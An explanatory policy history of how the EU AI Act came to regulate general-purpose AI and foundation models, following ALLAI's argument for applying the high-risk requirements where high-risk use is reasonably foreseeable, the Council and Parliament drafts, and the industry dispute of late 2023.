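# ALLAI's position on general-purpose AI and foundation models in the EU AI Act

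## How general-purpose AI became a problem for the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each wrote their own version, then reached a deal in December 2023 and adopted the law in 2024. Few parts of the law were as difficult for them as general-purpose AI (GPAI), which is AI that can serve many purposes rather than one fixed by its maker. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are a familiar example.

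ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, argued during the negotiations that general-purpose AI (GPAI) should meet at least the Act's requirements for high-risk AI wherever high-risk use is reasonably foreseeable. It had to argue for this because of how the Commission's proposal decided what counts as high-risk.

### Sorting AI by its purpose

Before drafting the proposal, the European Commission considered options ranging from a voluntary labelling scheme to mandatory requirements for every AI system, regardless of risk. It chose a middle option, explaining in the memorandum attached to the proposal that binding requirements would apply only to high-risk systems, while makers of other systems could follow a voluntary code of conduct. This kept compliance costs down, but it also made a system's obligations depend almost entirely on how the law classified it.

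The proposal had three levels. It banned some practices, including social scoring by governments and certain kinds of manipulation. It added no rules for most AI, such as spam filters and video games, apart from a few disclosure duties for chatbots, deepfakes and the like. The high-risk level was between these two. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, gives as examples exam scoring, AI in robot-assisted surgery and the evaluation of evidence in law enforcement. A provider, the company or body that develops a system and markets it under its own name, could sell a high-risk system only if the system met requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. The system's conformity had to be assessed before sale, and the provider could do this itself for most stand-alone systems.

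The European Commission's draft classified AI systems as high-risk based on their intended purpose, a test it took from product safety law and applied through two annexes. Annex II listed existing EU product laws, such as those on machinery, toys and medical devices. An AI system was high-risk if its maker intended it as a safety component of a product covered by these laws and the product already needed an outside check. Annex III listed stand-alone uses in sensitive areas. Its entries began with "AI systems intended to be used", followed by a use, such as determining access to educational institutions.

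The member states later settled on a definition of intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This works well enough for a lift or an exam-scoring program, because whoever built it can say what it is for.

The AI Act's risk categories work badly for general-purpose AI because, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, such a system is by definition not limited to a specific purpose that would place it in one. Suppose a developer trains a language model and offers it for answering questions, summarising and translating. The purposes it documents are not listed in Annex III, so it has none of the high-risk duties. A software firm then builds a tool on the model that ranks university applicants. That is an Annex III use, so the firm becomes the provider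 of a high-risk system. It must answer for training data it never saw and document design choices it did not make, while the developer, which could do both, has no duty to.

If the developer's system were instead treated as high-risk because someone might use it for admissions, nearly every general-purpose system would be high-risk, including those that people use only to translate menus. The Commission's proposal had no article on the question, and later drafts differed considerably in how they divided the work between the developer and the software firm.

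### The Council exempts the developer, then changes its mind

Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021 and wrote the first partial compromise, drawing on written comments from 18 member states. This text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November 2021, added an Article 52a on general-purpose AI systems. According to the accompanying summary, a general-purpose system should not count as having an intended purpose, so putting one on the market would not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

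Anyone who marketed or used a general-purpose system for a purpose that the Act covered would become the provider and take on the provider's duties, and so would anyone who built it into another system with such a purpose, whether or not they modified it. In the example, the software firm would have all the duties, and Article 52a did not oblige the developer to give it the information it would need. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* interpreted the text as excluding all general-purpose systems from the law. This is correct for the developer, but the system came back into scope once somebody put it to a regulated use.

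France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the previous approach. Its draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and added three new articles, 4a to 4c. The stated aim was to divide responsibility fairly along the value chain. Member states discussed the draft on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

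The French Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The provider of such a system had to meet the requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity, along with most of those on instructions for use. The list omitted logging and human oversight. The provider also had to carry out its own conformity assessment, monitor the system after release and keep the documentation for ten years. It had to cooperate with companies building high-risk systems on its product and give them the information they needed to comply.

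A short clause near the end of Article 4b required providers of general-purpose systems to read "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules as *possible use* as a high-risk system. This removed the basis of the Slovenian text, under which a developer with no purpose in mind escaped those rules.

Micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, however, did not have to comply with Article 4b. Article 4c also exempted providers of any size whose instructions explicitly excluded high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reasons to think that the system might be misused. The provider of a general-purpose system will nearly always have some reason to think so. How many providers could use this exemption would therefore have depended on how strictly the authorities interpreted "sufficient". A provider that learned of "statistically significant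 trends" of misuse had to act against them.

### The General Approach of December 2022

The Czech presidency, which followed in July 2022, kept the French structure but removed its immediate effect. Ministers received its final text as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) and adopted it on 6 December 2022 as the General Approach, the Council's negotiating position.

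Article 4b still covered general-purpose systems that may be used as high-risk systems or as components of them. It now went further on paper than the French version, because it referred to the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, restoring logging and human oversight. But none of those requirements would apply until the Commission had adopted implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation, to "specify and adapt" them. The Commission had up to 18 months after the law's entry into force to adopt them, and it had to take account of technical feasibility, the AI value chain and market developments. Most of the provider's other duties, including the conformity assessment, would start to apply on the same date as the requirements. Only the duty to cooperate with downstream companies and inform them did not depend on the implementing acts.

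The developer in the example might therefore have faced the full set of high-risk requirements with small adjustments, or much lighter obligations. The Council of the EU's press release of the same day, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), said that "certain requirements" would apply after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment, which suggests that the governments expected only some of the requirements to apply. The note to ministers also justified the use of implementing acts on more political grounds, since they would let the member states "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied.

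The opt-out remained, with small changes. A provider now had to exclude *all* high-risk uses. It also had to respond to misuse with "necessary and proportionate" measures even if the misuse did not form a statistically significant trend, which had been a condition in the French draft.

The member states' ambassadors agreed on the text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the ministers adopted the text within a week. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

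### Parliament regulates the model

Parliament moved more slowly and had time to react to the new systems. Gstrein and colleagues call its position of 14 June 2023 the first draft of the Act to take full account of them. The European Parliament's adopted amendments, titled *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), kept a definition of general-purpose AI systems but placed new duties a step earlier, on *foundation models*. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition of a foundation model as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

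A model in this sense is the trained component, and a system is the usable product built around it, including an interface and any other parts it needs. One model can be part of many systems, some general and some built for a single task. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* describes the relation the same way, quoting a draft recital.

Article 28b set out the duties. Before releasing a foundation model, its provider had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It had to apply data governance to its training data, and design and test the model for adequate performance, predictability and cybersecurity. It also had to give downstream companies technical documentation and clear instructions, and register the model in an EU database. Providers of generative models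 had further duties, including building in safeguards against illegal output and publishing a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

According to Gstrein and colleagues, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the member of Parliament Axel Voss, said the idea behind this was to consider the whole value chain. A language bias in a model is easiest to deal with early in development, whatever the model is later used for. The software firm in the example would still have been responsible for its admissions tool, but the model's developer would have had its own duties from the start, even if nobody ever built such a tool.

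The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note the Spanish presidency wrote that November while preparing a compromise, compares the two positions. Article 4b covered general-purpose *systems* that might be put to high-risk use, and let the Commission adjust the requirements later. Article 28b covered foundation *models* before they were built into a system, and set the requirements in the law itself. The note adds that the same concerns seemed to motivate both.

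The distinction is slightly blurred because the Council had also considered models. Article 4a of the Council's text applied the rules even to a general-purpose system that the provider placed on the market as a bare "pre-trained model". The two approaches differed more in what triggered the developer's duties. Article 4b based them on a possible high-risk use, and let the developer disclaim such uses, while Article 28b based them on the kind of model the developer had made, regardless of any disclaimer.

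Article 28b set out a separate list of requirements for foundation models. The list overlapped with the high-risk requirements on data and documentation but left out others, such as the rules on human oversight. By the summer of 2023, both institutions wanted to place obligations on developers, but neither had applied the high-risk chapter to them unchanged.

### ALLAI and its contributions

ALLAI is a Dutch foundation based in Amsterdam. Catelijne Muller, Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe founded it while they were the three Dutch members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission. Dignum and van Wynsberghe were co-rapporteurs of the group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The Commission derived the Act's high-risk requirements from those guidelines, and ALLAI wanted to extend these requirements to GPAI.

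Muller, a lawyer, leads ALLAI. She has also been AI rapporteur of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, workers and other civil society groups. In that role she presented the Committee's opinion on the Act. The Committee delivered the opinion on 22 September 2021, two months before the Slovenian draft, so it cannot have been a response to that draft's exemption in Article 52a.

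*AIA* (Muller and Schöppl, 2022), a written statement for a hearing in the German parliament, mentions general-purpose AI in a single sentence. ALLAI began to cover the subject more fully the next year, with its analysis of the General Approach. Except for the hearing, the dates below are the ones listed on ALLAI's website. The later items concern the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

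- 26 September 2022: hearing on the AI Act before the Bundestag's digital affairs committee
- 7 March 2023: policy analysis of the Council's General Approach, with GPAI among its topics
- 4 May 2023: policy brief on general-purpose AI and foundation models
- 16 September 2024: input to the consultation on the Code of Practice
- 3 December 2024: input on the first draft of the Code
- 7 April 2025: input on the third draft
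- 30 June 2025: open letter on the Code to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen
- 3 August 2025: analysis of the Code

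## ALLAI's case for applying the high-risk requirements

ALLAI made its case most fully in a policy brief, Muller's *General Purpose AI* (2023). The cover is dated 31 March, but the text includes events from the following weeks, and ALLAI posted it on 4 May, while Parliament was still working out its position. Much of the brief is about whether a developer could meet the high-risk requirements without knowing its customers' plans.

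### Few models behind many products

Muller begins by pointing to a trend toward fewer and larger models. These models can invent facts and carry biases, and nobody understands them well. When many products run on the same model, its flaws can spread to all of them, so she calls such models "singular points of failure".

She sees a similar concentration in data. Much of machine learning relies on a few benchmark datasets, which researchers often reuse without checking. One of her examples is ProPublica's COMPAS dataset of criminal reoffending records. AI fairness researchers use it widely, although a 2019 analysis pointed to a processing error that inflated the reoffending rate by more than 24%.

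Muller calls the result the homogeneity problem. Human recruiters are biased too, but their biases differ, and an applicant rejected by one can try elsewhere. If most employers used tools built on one model, the same applicants could be rejected every time.

Muller's argument is about what could happen, and she gives no figures on how many products already depended on each model. Even if she is right, the argument mainly shows that somebody should check a model before others build on it. A separate list of duties for developers, like the one Parliament was drafting, could also achieve that. Her case for the high-risk requirements in particular depends on how she would classify GPAI and what she thinks developers can do.

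### Reasonably foreseeable use

Muller argues that developers can try to foresee how a GPAI system will be used. Supporters of a separate status for GPAI had argued that nobody can determine its risk class in advance. Muller would treat a GPAI system as high-risk if it is reasonably foreseeable that it will serve as a high-risk system under Annex II or III, or as part of one, but would not count uses that nobody could reasonably have expected.

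She takes the idea from EU product safety law. A chair is for sitting on, but its maker can expect people to stand on it to change a light bulb. The Commission's 2022 proposal on product liability, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, uses the same idea. Under the proposal, whether a product is defective depends partly on its "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse".

ALLAI had not designed the test for GPAI. Muller credits it to the first paper in *AIA in-depth*, ALLAI's series on the Act, but ALLAI's summary of the series lists it under the later papers on classification and requirements. *AIA in-depth #3a* proposes using the test to decide whether any AI system is high-risk, and *AIA in-depth #3b* proposes using it to decide what a system must do to meet each requirement. The brief uses the test for both purposes.

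Muller found the same notion in the Council's Article 4b, "albeit in a slightly different manner". The Council's phrase "may be used" was broader, since a use can be possible without being reasonably foreseeable. But she disagreed with the plan to let the Commission set adapted requirements later. She had seen no overview of which requirements needed adapting, and thought the existing ones should apply.

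### A small firm with a CV-screening tool

Suppose a firm with a few employees builds a tool that scores job applicants. It sends each CV through an API to another company's large language model and shows the recruiter a ranking. The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* explains that the adopted Act excuses some Annex III systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. A tool that scores applicants on their CVs would therefore be hard to excuse.

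If the Act placed no requirements on the model's developer, the firm would have to meet every requirement itself. Muller thinks this might be too much for a small company, and that some requirements might be technically impossible to meet. Help from the developer would not solve the problem, because the firm would then depend entirely on the developer. She predicts that fewer firms would build on GPAI and that the power to innovate would concentrate further among its developers. Lighter rules for GPAI, though meant to protect innovation, could therefore stifle it.

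This is plausible, but Muller offers no cost estimates. The firm would depend on the developer under her own proposal too, but the developer would have legal duties of its own, so the firm would not have to negotiate for everything it needed. Developers could still try to limit their liability to such firms by contract, and Muller expected Parliament to propose banning such terms.

ALLAI proposed moving certain AI-driven decisions on hiring and dismissal from the high-risk list to the Act's prohibitions, which would have made them illegal regardless of how well they were documented.

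### Articles 9 to 15, one by one

An annex to the brief contains Muller's preliminary assessment of whether GPAI providers could meet each of the high-risk requirements.

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a continuous process for detecting and managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Muller considers this reasonable for a GPAI provider, which would have to pay particular attention to risks that reach other companies' products through the API. In the example, the developer might test whether the model scores a CV differently when only the applicant's name changes.

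Muller also uses Article 10, on data, to answer the objection that a GPAI provider cannot anticipate all the systems that will result from its model, because GPAI always needs further training before it can do a specialised job such as detecting tumours. Article 10(2)(g) requires a provider to identify gaps and shortcomings in its data and how to address them. On her reading, the developer must deliver a sound core and warn others about what is missing. For example, it might tell the CV firm that the training data included few CVs from people with vocational training, and the firm could then add some.

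Article 10(3) also requires data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Muller writes that GPAI providers could "easily" comply with this. That is hard to reconcile with her account of biased and badly labelled datasets, and a developer that trains on much of the public web has far more to check than the maker of a benchmark. Article 10(3) also has a more specific rule on data about the groups of people a system is meant for, which she thinks providers could follow for the uses they can reasonably know about. She suggests amending Article 10(4) along the same lines.

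ALLAI comments only briefly on Article 11, which requires technical documentation. It considers this requirement reasonable and even desirable, given GPAI providers' obligations to the companies that build on their systems.

Article 12 requires a system to be technically able to keep logs, so that people can trace how it worked. According to Muller, a downstream company cannot add this capability if the GPAI provider has left it out. This is only partly true, because the CV firm could record every CV it sent and every score it received, though not what happened inside the model, or perhaps even which version of the model produced a score. Muller also makes the commercial argument that nobody will use a GPAI system for high-risk purposes if it lacks proper logging.

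Article 13 requires transparency towards the companies that use a system, including instructions, a record of changes and technical measures that help people interpret the output. Muller thinks a GPAI provider can meet all of these requirements except the part of the instructions that describes human oversight measures for the deployer, the organisation using the finished system. A model developer can hardly tell a recruitment department who should review rejected applications. Without the rest of Article 13, GPAI systems would remain the "black boxes they often are", and the CV firm could not explain its own product.

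Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that humans can oversee them. Muller distinguishes between measures built into the system and those left to the deployer. The technical measures most likely have to be built into the core of the system, which only the GPAI provider controls. The provider probably could not meet the "4-eye requirement" in Article 14(5), under which two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it. That rule concerned remote biometric identification, so it would not affect the CV tool.

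ALLAI wanted Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to apply to all AI systems regardless of risk. Muller thinks GPAI providers could meet the requirement if the article referred to reasonably foreseeable use. She also argues that the article already deals with part of the retraining problem, because it has a rule for systems that "continue to learn" after release. This reading is strained, because the rule is about feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs return as its inputs, and not about a firm deliberately training a model on new CVs.

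The assessment assigns most of the work to the developer and leaves the deployer's oversight arrangements to the companies closer to the system's use. But Muller did not examine whether meeting the requirements was technically possible. She writes that if it is not, the system will fail to comply "no matter who is responsible".

Who is responsible does affect which products can be sold, though. If nobody can make a language model transparent enough for Article 13, and the duty lies with the CV firm alone, only that firm's CV tool is kept off the market. But if the model is high-risk in its own right, its developer cannot sell it to anyone, even for translating menus. The annex makes a good argument about how to divide the work, but it does not address how much GPAI would have remained on the European market.

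In 2022, Muller and Schöppl warned that providers' assessments of their own systems could become box-ticking exercises, and recommended outside assessment for all high-risk AI. The brief does not repeat this, although an unnoticed fault in a widely used model would do more damage than one in a single hiring tool.

### If every general-purpose system is high-risk

Muller concedes that, under her proposal, GPAI systems might always have to meet the high-risk requirements, even when people use them for low-risk purposes. She replies that compliance would improve the quality, reliability and trustworthiness of GPAI in general. Good documentation and security would benefit even a translation service. But she addresses only the benefits, and the Act's risk-based design was meant to spare low-risk uses the costs of compliance. She also does not discuss small companies that develop GPAI themselves,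 although the burden on small downstream firms is central to her case.

The concession also makes it unclear how much the word "reasonably" would have narrowed ALLAI's test. By the spring of 2023, anyone could foresee that employers would try language models on job applications. For these models, the test would have had much the same effect as a rule classifying them all as high-risk. The two might have differed only for more limited systems, such as a music generator.

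A similar dispute arose in 2026. The adopted Act kept intended purpose as its test, but the Commission interpreted that test broadly in its draft guidelines that May. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) explains that a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Industry critics objected that this would cover nearly every general-purpose model. Dantas replies in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that a provider can avoid the classification by genuinely limiting those uses, but not by adding a disclaimer while marketing the system for them.

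Muller does not say what would take a system out of the high-risk class under her test, and her brief does not discuss the opt-out that the Council offered to developers who excluded high-risk uses. If customers predictably ignored such an exclusion, high-risk use would still be "foreseeable" in the ordinary sense, so the exclusion would do little to take the system out of the class. There would be a stronger case for leaving out a model that reliably refused to rank job applicants.

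ALLAI regarded the high-risk requirements as a minimum. Muller writes that one "could even argue" for a higher standard, since a single GPAI system may end up in healthcare, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. ALLAI's *General Purpose AI & Foundation Models*, a short summary of the brief, states without qualification that these systems should meet a higher standard. For generative AI, Muller suggests extra requirements on intellectual property, manipulation, machine autonomy and emergent behaviour. She also wanted the Act to ban more forms of manipulation by AI, citing a Belgian man who died by suicide after a long conversation with a chatbot. She argues that transparency rules alone cannot deal with such effects.

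### The liability argument

The brief's section on liability has aged worst, because it relied on a proposed AI Liability Directive that the Commission later withdrew. The Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022, together with a revision of the product liability rules. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, people harmed by AI would have needed less evidence, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers, and under certain conditions a court would have presumed causation. Breaking the AI Act was one of the grounds for that presumption, so Muller argued that a GPAI provider outside the Act would also be "beyond the reach" of the directive.

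This claim was somewhat too strong even then. As Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains, the proposal aimed to give claimants more procedural protection in liability cases. Without it, an injured person could still have sued an exempt developer under national law, but would have found it harder to prove the case.

The proposal never became law. Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In September 2024, ALLAI's *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024) still listed it among the "major advancements" in regulation. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and the official notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of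 Commission proposals* (2025), appeared on 6 October.

The product liability revision did pass, as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). It covers damage that defective products cause to consumers, and products now include stand-alone software and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). A consumer who has excessive difficulty proving the defect or its link to the damage may need to show only that the defect or link was likely (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*).

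Some of Muller's argument still holds under this directive. Courts can presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety requirements, so a developer's duties under the AI Act may help a claimant. They would not help applicants whom a biased CV tool ranks too low, because the directive compensates for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone.

### From a warning about definitions to a welcome for Article 28b

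ALLAI's view on whether GPAI should have its own place in the Act, or at least its emphasis, changed over these months. In September 2022, Muller and Schöppl cautioned the Bundestag's digital affairs committee against defining general-purpose AI separately, since this could cause legal uncertainty and create loopholes. In the 2023 brief, Muller developed this argument by objecting that the Council's definition listed functions such as pattern detection "and others", when almost all current AI recognises patterns. She concluded that it was "virtually impossible" to define GPAI in a legally sound way.

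On 24 May 2023 the same committee held a hearing on generative AI. Muller's written statement (2023), *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, repeats most of the brief word for word, but omits the criticism of the Council's definition and the conclusion that a sound definition is virtually impossible. The committee asked which rules the Act needed for generative AI, and in particular what developers of foundation models should have to tell companies further down the supply chain. Muller welcomed the duties in Parliament's new Article 28b and listed them. She did not answer the committee's question about the threshold above which the high-risk rules should apply to applications based on generative AI.

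The two positions are partly compatible. A vague definition is most dangerous when it brings an exemption or lighter rules, because companies then have a reason to claim that they fit it. Article 28b gave them no such reason, since its definition brought extra duties. But the 2022 warning was about definitions in general, and it still partly applied, because a developer could try to argue that its model was *not* a foundation model. If it succeeded and its product had no high-risk purpose, neither set of rules would have applied.

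It is unclear whether Article 28b was meant to supplement the high-risk requirements or replace them, but Muller probably saw it as a supplement. In her statement, she still argues for applying the existing requirements to GPAI providers, and in another answer she says that the Act's risk-based approach and a systemic risk analysis could apply together. However, Parliament's text did not extend the high-risk chapter to foundation-model developers.

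Muller expressed no reservation about this, although Article 28b left out some of the things that, by her own assessment, only the developer could provide. It required suitable levels of interpretability and corrigibility, which would have helped with oversight, but the only logging it mentioned was of energy, resource use and other environmental effects. The CV firm would have received documentation and instructions from the developer, but no assurance that it could trace how the model had arrived at a score.

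## The case for exemption or lighter rules, and the dispute of late 2023

Opposition to these rules began before ChatGPT's release, after the French draft of May 2022 made developers of general-purpose AI responsible for possible high-risk uses. That September, BSA (2022), a trade association for software companies, led ten associations in asking the EU institutions to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. By November 2023, leading opponents had accepted some transparency duties, and the dispute had shifted to whether developers should have binding obligations or a code of conduct. This dispute put the whole law in doubt for a few weeks.

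### The industry's first objections

The ten associations based their argument on the Act's design, which tied obligations to risky uses. According to Tech Monitor, they objected that the law would now cover "a whole technology regardless of its risk classification".

The associations gave the example of a tool that extracts information from documents ranging from university transcripts to government forms, and that customers would adapt to their own needs. Under the French draft, the developer would have had to assess risks in advance for many unrelated sectors and keep monitoring the tool in use. The associations thought this monitoring might conflict with EU data protection law, since the documents could contain personal data. In its summary of the statement, BSA called such obligations "virtually impossible" and predicted severe effects on open-source development.

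The associations did accept that somebody should be responsible. Matteo Quattrocchi, BSA's policy director, told Tech Monitor that compliance duties should go to those best placed to deal with a problem. Muller started from much the same principle but concluded that the developer was often best placed.

### Three tiers and a breakdown

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, had to combine the Council's rules for general-purpose systems with Parliament's rules for foundation models. In October it proposed three tiers of rules, which the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) summarises. The first would require documentation, benchmark tests and internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for all foundation models. The second would add red-teaming by vetted outsiders for "very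 capable" models, identified by computing power. The third would cover general-purpose systems with many registered users.

The Forum, which represents European AI companies, issued its statement with three firms, including the German model developer Aleph Alpha. They rejected computing power as a way of sorting models into tiers, though they did not oppose tiers themselves. They argued that computing power had no bearing on risk, that any threshold would need constant updating, and that developers could easily get around it. Google (2023) also doubted that thresholds were the best proxies for risk in such a young field of research. DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by six technology associations, makes a similar objection to labels such as "highly capable".

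The Forum overstated its case in claiming that computation does not correlate with capability. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, which is why developers pay for them. The Forum also defined the measure as operations *per second*, which is a computer's speed, not the total work done in training.

But capability is not the same as risk, and this part of the objection has held up. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 academic article, considers a separate category for general-purpose AI models inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) questions whether training computation is a sufficient or even necessary criterion for risk. To test this, researchers would have to compare models' training computation with their results on tests of dangerous capabilities and with the harm they cause.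 The objection does not affect ALLAI's test, which depended on foreseeable use and needed no threshold.

Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reports that the negotiators made progress on 24 October. France and Germany, later joined publicly by Italy, then came out against the tiers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, opponents in a Council working group spoke on 9 November against any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, dates the deadlock to 10 November. That date fits the recollection of Kai Zenner, Axel Voss's adviser, who said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*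 that when Parliament's side left the room that Friday, he would have put the chance of success at 10% at most.

France and Germany each had a company to protect. Meyer (2023) points out in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the German government championed Aleph Alpha, and that Cédric O, a former French digital minister close to President Macron, led lobbying for the start-up Mistral. Protecting these companies is therefore a plausible motive for the governments' position, but this does not prove that the companies dictated it.

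Aleph Alpha had just endorsed quite demanding rules, stricter than those the three governments ended up asking for. Under the Forum's counter-proposal, every developer would have to document its model and training data, test the model internally and cooperate with the authorities. Developers that published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Other developers would need external red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards.

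### The French, German and Italian paper

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) began circulating on 18 November. The governments argued that the risks lay in applications of AI, not in the technology itself. They were willing to regulate general-purpose *systems*, but for foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no stricter tier for some models. In Meyer's example, the Act would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

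The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities and limits. It might include the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report breaches of the code to it. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them after an impact assessment if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency rules during an observation period.

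Voss rejected the proposal on Parliament's behalf. He wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, attacked the proposed instruments in *Protect the EU AI Act*. The institute argued that companies could ignore a voluntary code, noting that the Commission had been unable to stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's code on disinformation. It added that model cards were already common and depended on developers' own assessments.

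The paper proposed compulsory model cards and suggested a body to check them, so the Institute went too far in describing the proposal as exempting foundation models "entirely", as did Bareis in writing that there would be no external check. The stronger objection is that a developer could have published a poor model card and faced nothing worse than publicity until the EU had observed repeated breaches, studied them and created a sanction system.

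### The compromise text of 28 November

Another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The next day the Spanish presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a new text, in a note published by the Council of the EU. The text replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and set out duties for both models and systems.

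Every model provider would have to evaluate and document its model, give downstream companies the information they needed to comply with the Act, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model generated text, images, audio or video, the provider would also have to make the output detectable as artificial. Providers of models with systemic risk would have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

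Two presumptions determined which models belonged in this stricter group:

- **Training computation:** a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A machine performing a billion billion of them per second would need just over three years.
- **Reach:** a model had a significant impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

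Either was enough. A provider could try to show that its model was an exception, and the Commission could update both numbers or designate further models itself.

The presidency took up the idea of codes but, unlike the three-country paper, put the obligations in the law and made the codes a way to show compliance. A provider could follow an approved code of practice or demonstrate to the Commission that it complied in some other way. A footnote also allowed for model cards.

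The rules for general-purpose systems were closer to what ALLAI had asked for. If an organisation could use a system directly for at least one high-risk purpose, the system's provider had to list those purposes in the instructions and meet the high-risk requirements. This would have covered a chatbot that recruiters could ask to rank applicants. A developer whose system reached recruiters only through another firm's CV-screening tool would have had to give that firm information but not meet the requirements itself. ALLAI's test would have covered both developers. The Commission would still have adapted the requirements later, as in the General Approach, which Muller had opposed.

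Providers could again exclude high-risk uses, but no longer just by stating the exclusion. Another footnote described a planned recital under which they were expected to inform deployers of the limits and provide "proper technical means" of preventing such uses, for example by making the system refuse certain prompts. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not create duties by itself, so this safeguard was weaker than an article. It was still a considerable change from the General Approach. Adam Leon Smith, an industry representative to the EU's AI standards group, told Tech Monitor in 2022 that developers could use the earlier opt-out by adding "an extra line or two" to their documentation.

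On 30 November, the German AI Association (2023) welcomed the efforts to reconcile the two sides. LAist reported that negotiators reached a tentative compromise on foundation models early in the final talks, which began in December, despite opposition led by France.

### Can developers foresee high-risk uses?

The document-reading tool is a poor example for the industry's side. A developer that expects its tool to read university transcripts can also expect some universities to use it for admissions, a high-risk use. The developer cannot know which university or applicants will be involved, or how much weight the output will have in a decision. Muller's argument for classifying a system required only that the developer could foresee its general uses, but to meet some of the requirements a developer needs more detailed knowledge, particularly for the rule on data about the people a system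 is meant for.

Leon Smith argued that the risk may be greater when someone uses a component in a way its developers did not foresee. This is a good reason not to exempt developers, but it is also a problem for ALLAI's test, which leaves out uses nobody could reasonably expect.

Other opponents of an exemption relied less on foresight. Maximilian Gahntz argues in Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter to Parliament's negotiators, that some risks depend on context, but that the original developer is best placed, or the only one able, to address others. Biased training data is one example, though a developer that does not know how the model will be used may not know which biases will matter most.

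Developers could settle much of this by listing the high-risk uses they expect before releasing a model, then comparing the list a year later with what their business customers have built. ALLAI's test would look workable if the list had missed only a few unusual products, but if it had missed a large share, there would be a stronger case for duties that do not depend on use, like those in Parliament's Article 28b.

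### Who is able to comply?

The strongest evidence on feasibility came after the dispute. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that providers of general-purpose models could take. At least 91% considered each one technically feasible. Depending on the type of risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be effective.

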